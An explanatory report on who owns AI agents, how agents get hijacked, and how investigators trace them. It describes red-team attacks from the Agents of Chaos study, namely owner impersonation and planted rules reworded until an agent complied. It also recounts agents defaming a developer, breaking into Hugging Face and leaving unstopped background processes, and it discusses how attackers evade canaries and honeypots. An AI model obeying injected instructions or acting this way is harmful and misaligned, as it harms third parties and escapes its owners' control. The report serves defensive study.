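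Whether someone has hijacked an agent depends only on who has the right to decide what the agent is for. Suppose a technician has left a firm, but the agent's settings file still lists her as its owner. If she writes from her new job to ask for a list of suppliers, and the agent sends one, she is an outsider using the firm's access. The right to decide what an agent is for normally comes from a contract, which may be vague. A firm may think it bought an agent while the contractor thinks it is renting the agent out.

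### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when people other than their owners give them instructions. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents. Each had its own virtual machine, a memory, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat service. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could run commands freely and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

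The paper defines the owner as the person who first configures the agent, controls its machine and can change its permissions. This definition combines two roles that the table above lists separately, which caused no trouble in a laboratory where the same person had both roles. Nine of the eleven case studies began with someone who didn't own the agent.

| Case | Who gave the instruction | What happened |
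|---|---|---|
| 1. Deleting a secret | Non-owner | The agent wiped its own email program, but the email stayed on the provider's server |
| 2. Commands and emails | Non-owners | The agents complied with most requests |
| 3. Private data | Non-owner | The agent refused to give out a Social Security number, then disclosed the whole email containing it |
| 4. Endless tasks | Non-owner | Two agents answered each other for at least nine days |
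| 5. Overload | Non-owner | About ten large attachments put the email server out of action |
| 6. Sensitive topics | A researcher | The model vendor's service cut off answers about Hong Kong politics |
| 7. Guilt | Non-owner | The agent deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the chat server |
| 8. False owner | Non-owner posing as the owner | The agent handed over administrative access |
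| 9. Teaching a skill | Researchers | One agent helped another to download papers |
| 10. Planted rules | Non-owner, through a shared document | The agent tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server |
| 11. Defamation | Non-owner posing as the owner | The agent emailed a false accusation to its contacts |

In the second case, a researcher told an agent, Ash, that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine messages. When the same researcher asked another agent, Doug, for a meeting with its owner, Doug treated the request as suspicious and refused, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

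In the false-owner case, the conversation's history affected whether Ash detected an impostor. After Ash refused a researcher's requests, the researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match Chris's and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. This time Ash accepted the name and deleted its memory and settings files when told to. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

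In the tenth case, a researcher persuaded Ash, without posing as its owner, to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. Shapira and colleagues report in a revised version of the paper that Ash refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the rules, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, until Ash complied in every case. Ash also passed the link to another agent without being asked.

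An agent can also be too suspicious to help its real owner. In one of five further tests, a researcher emailed Doug and another agent, Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that a thief controlled Andy's chat account. Both agents rightly rejected the email, but they checked its story by asking that same chat account. A thief would also have said that nothing was wrong. If the warning had been true, Andy could not have persuaded his agents to trust him again.

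The study doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and didn't document every failed attempt. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of the channels an agent reads. A business can't fully follow that advice if its agent answers email from the public.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault for the wiped email program lies with the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, OpenClaw's developers or the company that trained the model, but they reach no verdict. They conclude that under current designs responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable", and that builders and deployers should at least state what human oversight exists. This seems right about blame, since several people could have prevented the damage. Ownership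 was much clearer. Everyone in the laboratory knew that Ash was Chris's agent. Ash had no reliable way to tell who Chris was, but it obeyed him when it recognised him. It had been promising for an hour or more to leave the server, and it stopped after one message from him.

### Ownership in a text file

One of the text files that OpenClaw adds to the prompt holds the user's name and other details. The file has several weaknesses as a record of ownership.

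A name doesn't prove who someone is, because anyone can type it. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's permanent Discord ID to the agent's instructions, which would have exposed the fake Chris in the private channel. However, a Discord ID wouldn't help the agent verify who sent an email.

The agent can rewrite the file, so anyone who persuades it to replace the owner's name changes the record it will check the next time the real owner objects. Unless the operator keeps a history of edits, nobody can tell afterwards who wrote which line. People outside the machine can't see the file, so a stranger who receives an abusive message from the agent can't use the file to identify the owner.

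Making the file read-only prevents the edits but not the impersonation. A better remedy is to have the harness, instead of the model, check the sender's account against a list that the agent can't alter, and refuse administrative commands from any account not on it. A persuasive message then makes no difference to the check. The check still fails if somebody steals the owner's account, and it doesn't stop instructions hidden in ordinary email.

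### Making ownership checkable

People who encounter an unfamiliar agent need a record they can consult without trusting the agent itself. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed three connected mechanisms. Identity binding verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. Certification attaches claims about the agent that others can check, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID uniquely identifies one instance of an agent, meaning a copy with its own user, history and memory. The ID can also carry the information from identity binding and certification.

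Existing identifiers can partly link an agent's actions to its owner. A website can link an access token to a customer's account, but the token doesn't connect the agent's behaviour there with its behaviour on another site, or with helper agents it has created. Internet addresses change, and several people may share one.

A registry would list which party answers for each ID, much as vehicle registries do for number plates. Chan and colleagues leave open whether agents should have one. They do hold that an ID needs cryptography to prevent forgery. For the bill-checking agent, a scheme like the one that secures websites could work as follows:

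1. The firm creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the firm's signatures.
2. The agent's harness creates its own pair of keys. The firm signs a certificate stating that the agent's public key belongs to its bill-checking agent until 31 December.
3. When the agent contacts a supplier, the supplier's software sends a random number. The harness signs it with the agent's secret key and returns it with the certificate.
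4. The supplier's software checks both signatures, and checks that the firm hasn't revoked the certificate.

An impostor can copy the certificate but can't sign the random number without the secret key. That key should stay in the harness or in separate hardware, because an injected instruction could get the model to output anything in its prompt. A registry or a certifying company also has to confirm that the firm's public key belongs to the real firm.

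A valid signature shows that the firm vouches for the agent, but not that the firm wanted a particular message sent. If an outsider hijacks the agent, the harness will sign the outsider's messages too, though the supplier will still know which firm to ask about them.

Companies that issue certifications can be unreliable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study found that sites TRUSTe had certified were less trustworthy than sites without its seal.

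### How far adoption has got

Agent IDs are useful only if the people and services that deal with an agent can recognise them, so early adopters gain little. In some places, agents can already be traced to their owners without IDs. A bank knows who its customers are, so it can link an agent's payments to the customer whose account it uses. When Chan and colleagues wrote, no comparable system covered dealings between agents.

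NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorization and security among its priorities. Its AI centre, CAISI, invited companies in finance, health care and education to describe the obstacles they face, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

In a separate project, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on 5 February. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. It also asks how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the aim is to trace an action to the agent that performed it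 and then to the person who gave it the authority to act. NIST wants to adapt existing login standards such as OAuth and OpenID Connect instead of inventing new ones.

These are questions for consultation, and the paper imposes no requirements. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a 10 November conference session on NIST's next steps, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. A supplier that receives a message from an unfamiliar agent still has no standard way to look up the agent's owner.

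### Privacy, theft and operators who don't register

IDs could make it easy to track people online through their agents. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Leaked records could also help attackers choose valuable agents to target and plant injected text on the sites those agents visit.

They reply that binding an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only when the law requires, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The supplier might learn only that a real person answers for the agent. This answers much of the objection, but the intermediary would itself become an attractive target, and someone would have to decide who may ask for a name. Giving an agent a different ID on each site would protect privacy further, but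 it would make it harder for investigators to see that the same agent had caused trouble on several sites.

Thieves can also steal IDs. Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, attracted 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that a badly configured database let anyone post as any agent on the site. Readers could not have distinguished these posts from the agent's own.

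Owners can revoke a stolen key and issue a new one, which they can't do with a name in a text file. Keys that expire after a few hours also limit the damage. But until the owner notices the theft, the ID leads to an innocent person, so investigators should use it to find someone to ask, not as proof of guilt.

Malicious operators have a strong incentive not to register. Services could restrict agents without IDs, much as browsers flag websites that lack a secure connection. This is hard to enforce, because a service that also deals with people and ordinary software has to work out which visitors are agents. A criminal could also register through a shell company.

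The objection is much weaker for hijacked agents, because their owners are usually honest people who would want to know. Registration makes these owners easier to find, just as number plates help the police return stolen cars even though some robbers use false plates. But if services trust registered agents more, registration may also make those agents more tempting to hijack.

### An agent whose creator has left

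There is little evidence about abandoned agents. The closest is the endless-tasks case in *Agents of Chaos*, in which a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep watching a file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. Ash's owner was still around to stop the programs, but if he had left, they could have run for as long as the machine did.

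Suppose the firm changes IT contractors and everyone forgets the bill-checking agent, which runs on a computer under a desk. The old contractor keeps paying the reseller automatically. The settings file leads to the technician, who left long ago. The registry entry made at installation leads to the old contractor, who may not reply. The certificate works best because it leads to the firm, which still exists and has the right to decide what the agent does.

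Expiry helps even if nobody remembers the agent. If its certificate lapses on 31 December and the accounting software rejects expired ones, the agent loses its access without anyone having to find it. But a missed renewal could also stop an agent that people depend on, such as one that delivers urgent laboratory results, so the system should warn several people well before the certificate expires.

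Hobbyists' agents are harder to trace, because there may be no organisation behind them. The best lead is then the payment to the model vendor. These agents often stop only when the card expires and the vendor cuts off access. An agent that runs an open model on its creator's own computer involves no vendor payment, so there is none to trace, and the agent can keep running as long as the computer has power.

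Someone may also want to take over an abandoned agent. It could be the firm's new contractor, who has a good reason, or an impostor who has noticed that the bookkeeper's login still works. The agent can't tell them apart any better than Doug and Mira could have recognised a locked-out Andy. A registry would need to ask the firm before transferring the agent, and until the firm answers, revoking the agent's access is safer than letting anyone take it over.

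### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new code and had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) recounts. The post was about 1,100 words long.

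At first, nobody knew who owned the agent that had published a hit piece on Shambaugh. It was still active on GitHub, and no one had claimed responsibility, when The Decoder covered the case in *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. Shambaugh's blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, asked people with OpenClaw agents to check whether the agent was theirs. He asked anyone who claimed it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

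This was a sensible test of control, but it could not establish a right to the agent, because an outsider who had stolen the agent's password would pass and an owner who had lost it would fail. The agent's own statements did not help either, because in one comment it appeared to say that it had deployed itself.

The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* confirms. They described the agent as a social experiment, denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and left the agent running for six days afterwards. They had switched between models from several vendors, so no single company saw everything the agent did. That would complicate any attempt to trace the agent with a canary, a distinctive signal that investigators plant and later look for in a vendor's logs.

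Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was posing as an agent at 5%. None of these explanations involves an outsider, so this was probably not a hijacking. The operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared in the agent's personality file, which both the operator and the agent could edit. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, where strangers' posts could have influenced its edits, and only a history of the file could show whether they did.

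A voluntary registry would probably not have identified this operator, who had given the agent separate accounts and stayed anonymous even after coming forward. It might have worked better for GitHub to require verified contact details. GitHub could then have passed on Shambaugh's complaint within hours without telling him the operator's name. That confidentiality would have been valuable, because Shambaugh feared a witch hunt and kept private the clues he found to the operator's location. He still wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners, and wants platforms to be obliged to enforce them. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record.

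## Tracing an unknown agent to the account behind it

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Its staff detected the intrusion within days and reconstructed much of what the agents had done, but couldn't tell who was running them. They found out from OpenAI, which had been running the agents in an internal test and was investigating its own alert.

These agents broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. Nobody had hijacked them, but Hugging Face's logs would have looked much the same if an outsider had been giving the orders, so the case still shows how little a victim can learn about an agent from outside.

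### Two investigations of one intrusion

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of its production systems | The test is running, and nobody connects it with Hugging Face |
| 16 | Announces the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it | Learns of the intrusion from the announcement |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI, one of its customers | Asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
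| 19 | | Receives an alert about its research systems and traces it to a cybersecurity test |
| 20 | Confirms that details from the two investigations match | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company could learn about an attack on its systems. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events, including the commands the agents had run and the credentials they had touched. The activity came from many short-lived machines, and the control channel kept moving between public services. From this, the staff inferred that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, probably using a harness built for security research. They didn't know whether it ran on a vendor's model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight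 model, in which case there might have been no vendor to ask.

The investigators first tried to read the log with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts in its research systems. Its responders soon knew which test had caused the activity, but OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. Two days before the alert, OpenAI staff had asked Hugging Face about the intrusion as worried customers.

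Three details connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. When they warned Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

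The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of them on the public internet, where another thief could have found them too. The server name and the storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence. All three were ordinary forensic clues that the agents happened to leave behind, and they were useful only because OpenAI had noticed a problem on its own side. The match came nine days after the break-in began.

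The agents' choice of targets was another clue. According to a summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently connected with two cybersecurity tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym. This suggests that somebody running those tests was responsible, but that could have been any AI company or university. A wrong guess could have had serious consequences. Schneier thinks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

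Investigators can link later incidents to an agent by its behaviour once they have a known case to compare them with. In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne told Reuters that the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI had already disclosed part of the May activity, which supports the match. A company can hold the relevant logs for months without knowing that it should search them. After an incident at the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's employees reportedly realised that their AI was responsible only after an outside group had found the activity.

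### Recognising that a visitor is an agent

Before anyone can trace an agent, they have to suspect that it is one. Agents can be hard to spot because sites receive huge numbers of visits from simple automated scripts, and an agent using an ordinary browser can look like a person.

Honeypots provide some of the evidence on how to tell them apart. Unlike the traps that an operator puts in its own agent's tool list, these decoys are meant for other people's agents. In late 2024, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, adapted an existing honeypot that imitates a poorly protected server. It added two tests:

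- The decoy's text contained instructions that an AI agent might follow. A script wouldn't understand them, and a human intruder would have little reason to obey them.
- The software timed the reply, because a language model answers much faster than a person who has to read and type.

Either test alone can mislead. A curious person may answer the planted question, and a script also replies quickly. A visitor that follows a plain-English instruction within a second or two is probably an agent.

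By early 2026 the project had recorded over 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen visitors looked like possible agents, and three of them passed both tests, or about one confirmed agent per seven million attempts, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who reviewed agent honeypots for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Agents weren't necessarily as rare elsewhere, because the decoys looked like low-value servers, which mostly attract opportunistic scanning, and the tests could detect only agents working without human help.

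The first test is also getting weaker. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a November paper on identifying the models and harnesses behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions. An agent that ignores the planted question may look like a script, so the resistance to prompt injection that protects the office assistant also makes attackers' agents harder to recognise.

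Mittelsteadt and colleagues list other ways to spot an agent. A site can include characters that a language model reads differently from a person, or show so much text that only a machine could absorb it quickly. It can also watch how a visitor explores and responds to a failed command. Few of these methods have been tested against advanced agents that try to hide, so the review recommends combining several. An attacker can defeat the timing test by adding delays, although this slows the attack. Disguise doesn't prove bad intent, since a study cited in the review found that six of 30 ordinary web-using agents imitated human visitors.

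Agents may recognise the decoy, too. One attack agent described in *Say Shibboleth* identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the signs to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. Decoys that use a language model to write their replies seem to do better. In tests reported by *Honeyval* (2026), they largely fooled hacking agents and kept most of them engaged for longer than decoys with fixed rules did. They also usually cost less to run than the attacking agents.

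A honeypot can sometimes show which model an agent uses. Some vendors watermark their models' text with a statistical pattern that software can detect, and *Say Shibboleth* explores other ways to identify a model and its harness. Knowing the model helps an investigator decide which vendor to approach first, but it doesn't identify the account, because thousands of customers may use the same model.

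Some defenders try to run their own code on the attacker's machine. *Say Shibboleth* describes BlackSea, a system that does this with booby-trapped files on a honeypot. But if the visitor is a hijacked agent, the machine belongs to the hijacker's victim, and the defender has broken into it too.

### The canary protocol

Chocron and colleagues call the missing step agent attribution, which means linking an observed agent's action to the account or operator responsible. They accept that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they worry that each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them.

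An agent that uses a hosted model sends the vendor much of what it reads. One proposed way to trace such an agent is to show it a distinctive signal, which the vendor can then look for in its logs to find the agent's account.

Suppose an outsider hijacks the forgotten bill-checking agent in the firm's office. The agent opens web chats with a supplier under invented names and asks about other customers' orders. It has no agent ID, and the supplier can see only the chats. The abuse team at the company that runs the chat service takes on the case.

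1. **Inject.** The abuse team works out what the agent has to read to continue, and puts a signal there. Its next reply includes a made-up case number, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The team keeps the number secret and notes that it sent the reply at 14:05.
2. **Request.** The team sends the case number to every participating vendor, because it doesn't know which one hosts the agent's model. It asks them to search from 14:04 to 14:07, which allows for delays and for clocks that disagree.
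3. **Search.** Each vendor searches the text its models received in those three minutes. The search takes place on the vendor's own systems, so the abuse team doesn't see unrelated conversations.
4. **Return.** A vendor that finds the number identifies the session and the account. It can warn the customer, slow the account down or suspend it. It can also give the result to the abuse team for further investigation or legal proceedings.

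This method works best when the investigator can reach the agent directly, through a chat, phone line or support address. Otherwise the investigator has to guess where the agent will go next and leave signals there. For example, if the agent has been visiting a company's servers in numerical order, the investigator could put a marked file on the next server and use software to record when something opens it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search misses it, but the wrong guess doesn't by itself implicate anyone else.

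#### Lexical canaries

The case number is a lexical canary, a distinctive string that the vendor finds by exact or near-exact matching. A lexical canary can be a code, a filename or any other sequence unique within the time window.

Lexical canaries work well on most hijacked agents. The case number is already in the vendor's logs by the time the model reads the supplier's reply, so an outsider's order to ignore case numbers comes too late. To keep the number out of the logs, the outsider would need to control the harness or something else that processes the text before the model does.

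Ordinary processing can also destroy an exact string. A phone agent may mishear the code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before its main model reads it. A malicious operator can have a separate program rewrite everything before the agent reads it.

#### Semantic canaries

A semantic canary depends on the content's meaning, style, behaviour, function or structure instead of its exact words, so that it survives rewriting. The vendor finds it with a classifier. On a phone call, the canary might be the caller's mood or how the caller frames a problem, and on a web page it might be the layout or purpose.

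Many conversations share any one of these properties, so the protocol uses a secret combination. The investigator starts with a list of *n* possible properties, draws *k* of them at random and works them into the text. A session matches if the vendor finds at least *m* of those *k*:

number of secret properties found in the session ≥ *m*

There are 142,506 ways to choose a secret set of five from a list of 30. The abuse team might draw short sentences, a mention of travel, an apology, worry about cost and a question at the end of each message. If *m* is three, a session matches if it has any three of these, so it still matches when two are lost. Raising *m* reduces false matches but means more marked sessions are missed.

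The protocol assumes that an attacker knows the whole list and the values of *k* and *m*, but not which properties the investigator drew. Chocron and colleagues look for properties that are neither rare nor very common in ordinary text, so that a marked conversation doesn't stand out. They also prefer properties that the agent needs for its work, so that removing them makes the agent less effective. For example, a scam agent that deletes every sign of its victim's worries has less to exploit.

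### What the tests found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on conversations, on web pages and on an agent solving hacking challenges. In the conversations and hacking challenges, the protocol exactly recovered every lexical canary that reached the model's input. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the string through the agent's preprocessing. Conventional extraction software kept almost all the visible strings they report, and each also survived extraction by a language model more than 60% of the time, but they report only the best eight of 30.

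The tests of the semantic canaries were harder. For the results below, the investigator planted five properties. "Rephrased" means an attacker paraphrased everything without knowing the list, and "targeted" means the attacker knew the list and rewrote each property it found.

| Domain | Required matches | Recovered, no rewriting | Recovered, rephrased | Recovered, targeted | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
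| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions or pages that match anyway. On web pages, requiring all five properties would cut it from 10.6% to 2.0%, but recovery would fall to 86.3%.

Simple paraphrasing had little effect on the tests, except in conversations. Targeted rewriting almost defeated the conversation test, apparently because a short message expresses each property in only one or two places. A web page repeats its purpose in the menu, headings and text, so an attacker who changes one may leave the others unchanged.

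Planting more signals helps tracing withstand rewriting. With nine properties in a conversation, targeted rewriting reduced recovery only from 100% to 84.7%. It also made messages more than twice as long and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers, which could ruin a fraud that depends on a correct account number. But the nine-property test doesn't show how much rewriting would degrade messages in a conversation with five properties, where it was much more successful at reducing recovery.

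An attacker could instead discard every conversation that might be marked, but without knowing which properties are secret, the attacker has to count all 30. In a test that required six matches out of nine, this meant discarding 84% of unmarked conversations. That would badly hurt a scammer who needs many victims, though an intruder with one valuable target might accept it.

These figures are probably better than a vendor would get at first. The conversations were synthetic, and the hacking agent used a small open model. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to analyze. The researchers didn't test versions of equal length. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The researchers also didn't search a commercial vendor's real customer logs in any of the tests.

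### Searching 1,000 conversations

Suppose the abuse team uses semantic canaries because it suspects something is rewriting the supplier's messages. One vendor has 1,000 unmarked conversations in the time window, plus the bill-checking agent's marked one. If the search checks five properties and requires three to match, it should return about 15 false matches and has a 96.4% chance of including the right session.

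| Setting | Chance of finding the agent | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 properties | 96.4% | 15 | About 6% |
| 6 of 9 properties | 79.0% | 2 | About 28% |

The stricter setting reduces the false-match rate to 0.20%, but misses the agent about one time in five. Even at this setting, most matches would point to innocent customers. If the vendor had 100,000 conversations in the window, it could expect about 200 false matches, and asking more vendors would add more.

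The two rows may not be fully comparable. The 84% figure implies that at least 84% of unmarked conversations contained six or more of the 30 properties. A random set of five should then produce three matches in at least 3.5% of conversations, more than twice the reported 1.5%. The researchers probably used stricter detector settings in the first test. A vendor would have to measure both rates with the detectors it plans to use.

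If the agent returns the next day, the abuse team could narrow the results by planting a new set of five properties and looking for an account that matches both times. If errors were independent, the false-match rate would fall to 1.5% × 1.5%, or about 0.02%, with a 93% chance of finding the agent twice. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a customer whose agent handles many similar complaints could match repeatedly. The calculation also assumes that each account has one conversation in each window. A large reseller with hundreds of conversations would match far more often by chance.

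The team should try a case number first where possible. An exact match on a long random code is very unlikely to be accidental, so the team needs the semantic search only if the code doesn't arrive.

### Why a match is a lead

Even a perfect match shows only that a model call from a certain account contained the signal, and an innocent person can cause that. If the supplier's employee pastes the strange chat into an AI assistant to ask about it, the case number will appear in the supplier's account. A search company's agent or a student's agent could read a marked web page. An attacker who suspects that a text contains a canary could also forward it to somebody else's agent to direct suspicion there.

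The vendor can rule out many of these by reading the matching session, because a request to explain a suspicious chat looks quite different from an agent's tool call that sends the next message in it. Investigators can then compare the times of the account's model calls with the times the supplier received messages. If each message arrives seconds after a matching call, over an hour of conversation, the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

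A weak match can justify reviewing a session but not suspending an account, because a suspension might interrupt a hospital's laboratory results. Chocron and colleagues recommend that only authorised parties make tracing requests, that vendors record the requests, and that people review matches before acting.

### Where tracing fails

The canary protocol doesn't cover agents that run on their operator's own model, a possibility that Hugging Face couldn't rule out on 16 July. Chocron and colleagues argue that many attackers still prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. Vendors can therefore help with tracing for now, but a criminal who fears being traced can choose a good open-weight model instead.

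Tracing can also fail when the agent runs on a hosted model. The vendor has to keep logs, take part in the scheme and search honestly, and investigators have to know that the vendor exists. Some small companies that host open models may ignore a request from abroad. OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model in an internal test, so a search limited to customers' accounts would have missed them.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that some attackers already spread their work over several vendors. Changing vendors halfway through a chat may not defeat a canary, because many harnesses resend the whole conversation with each request. But if a separate helper agent reads each message and the helpers use different vendors, each vendor may receive fewer than *m* of the secret properties.

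Planting a canary can conflict with containment, because the investigator has to do it while the agent is still reading, but the victim usually wants to shut the agent out immediately. Hugging Face might have learned more by leaving a marked file for the agents, but it would have had to let them stay in its systems longer. A honeypot is a safer compromise if the agent can be diverted there. Clifford Stoll did something similar in 1986, when he used bait to track a West German hacker who had broken into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

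#### Privacy

The protocol has one clear privacy advantage over giving every agent a permanent ID, because honest operators don't have to identify themselves to every site they visit. The vendor searches only a few minutes of logs, and only after a complaint. But a semantic search runs a classifier over everyone's conversations in those minutes. In the example with 1,000 conversations, someone may then read the sessions of about 15 innocent customers.

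Governments could also misuse canaries. The police in a repressive country might place a unique phrase on a dissident website and ask vendors which accounts' agents had read it. Because the phrase appears nowhere else, the search would work extremely well. Chocron and colleagues rely on vendors to check who is asking and why, limit the number of requests, and keep records for auditors. These protections are sensible, but they depend on the vendor being willing and legally able to refuse. Restricting searches to signals sent directly to a misbehaving agent, rather than placed on public pages, would prevent much of this abuse but would also make some real attackers impossible to trace.

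#### When the account belongs to a victim

Tracing an agent to the correct account can lead to someone who did nothing wrong, because the vendor's logs show the same company whether a thief is using its stolen key or an outsider has hijacked its agent. Suspending the account might stop both, but the company still needs to know whether to replace a key or quarantine an agent.

The matching session can help distinguish a thief, a hijacked agent and a malicious operator. A thief's session will probably contain the thief's own system prompt and tools, which the company won't recognise. A hijacked agent's session will usually contain the owner's normal instructions and tools, along with text from an outsider. A malicious operator's standing instructions may contain orders to attack, although a clever operator could stage a hijacking.

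For the bill-checking agent, the vendor finds instructions to compare bills with orders, followed by a planted request to collect information about other customers. The account belongs to the reseller, so the abuse team still has to go through the reseller and the IT contractor to reach the firm.

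## Notifying the owner

The vendor could stop the bill-checking agent by closing the reseller's account, but this would also cut off the reseller's other customers. It would be better for the firm to stop the agent. For that to happen, a warning has to reach the firm, and the firm has to believe it.

### Who tells whom

| Sender and recipient | What the sender knows | What the sender lacks |
|---|---|---|
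| Operator's security team to the owner | Prompts, tool calls, and what it has cut off | Whether anyone at the firm asked for the action |
| Model vendor to the account holder | The text and time of the model calls | What the tools did, and whether the account holder owns the agent |
| Victim or researcher to an unknown owner | The messages or traffic that arrived, and the damage | Who the owner is, and whether the owner ordered the attack |
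| Owner to the people the agent harmed | What the agent sent, and to whom | What the outsider has done with it since |

Vendors can automate part of the notification. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The system is designed to detect agents that misread their users' instructions, so it might also detect some hijacked ones. A customer who signs up for alerts receives a message containing only an ID. The customer's software uses the ID and its own key to fetch the alert, which identifies the model call. The alert usually also gives a category of concern, but may not if, for example, the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement.

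An alert isn't proof that the agent disobeyed anyone. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may already have sent an email before the system raises an alert. OpenAI therefore tells customers to stop the task, keep the relevant records, and have the person responsible compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The system doesn't monitor requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface.

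An alert about the bill-checking agent would go to the reseller, which can't judge whether the firm wanted a bill paid. The reseller would need to know which customer the alert concerns and have a contact there who answers quickly. A contract could require the reseller to pass on such alerts within a few hours.

Victims have a harder choice, because they can't tell an owner who would be grateful for a warning from one who ordered the attack. A direct message would give a malicious operator time to move, which the victim can avoid by going through the model vendor or a national incident-response team. An account name is weak evidence of who owns an agent, even when it is correct, because anyone could have chosen it. For example, OpenAI's test agents used a German wiki as a message board, and about half their accounts had names referring to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI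 agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

The owner has to warn the people the agent harmed. If the office assistant sent a client's contract to a stranger, the firm can tell the client which document went out, when, and to what address. The firm should also warn anyone whose agent received messages from the assistant, since those messages may have carried the stranger's instructions.

### Why the notice must go out-of-band

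Suppose the contractor emails the office manager at 10:40 to report that someone has hijacked the assistant. If the assistant still has access to the inbox, it will read the email at its 11:00 check, perhaps before the manager does. The hijacker could have it archive the warning, forward it to them, or reply in the manager's name that everything is fine, which might lead the contractor to close the case.

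A vendor's alert can simply go missing if it arrives in a system that the agent can edit. OpenClaw's suppressed replies helped to hide the Agent Commander takeover in a similar way.

The contractor should telephone the manager, using a number recorded before the incident, or visit the office. A text message to the manager's own phone also works, unless the assistant can read those messages through a linked computer. Quarantining the assistant first reduces the risk that the outsider will read an emailed warning but doesn't remove it, because the outsider may have copied the mailbox password or set up a forwarding rule.

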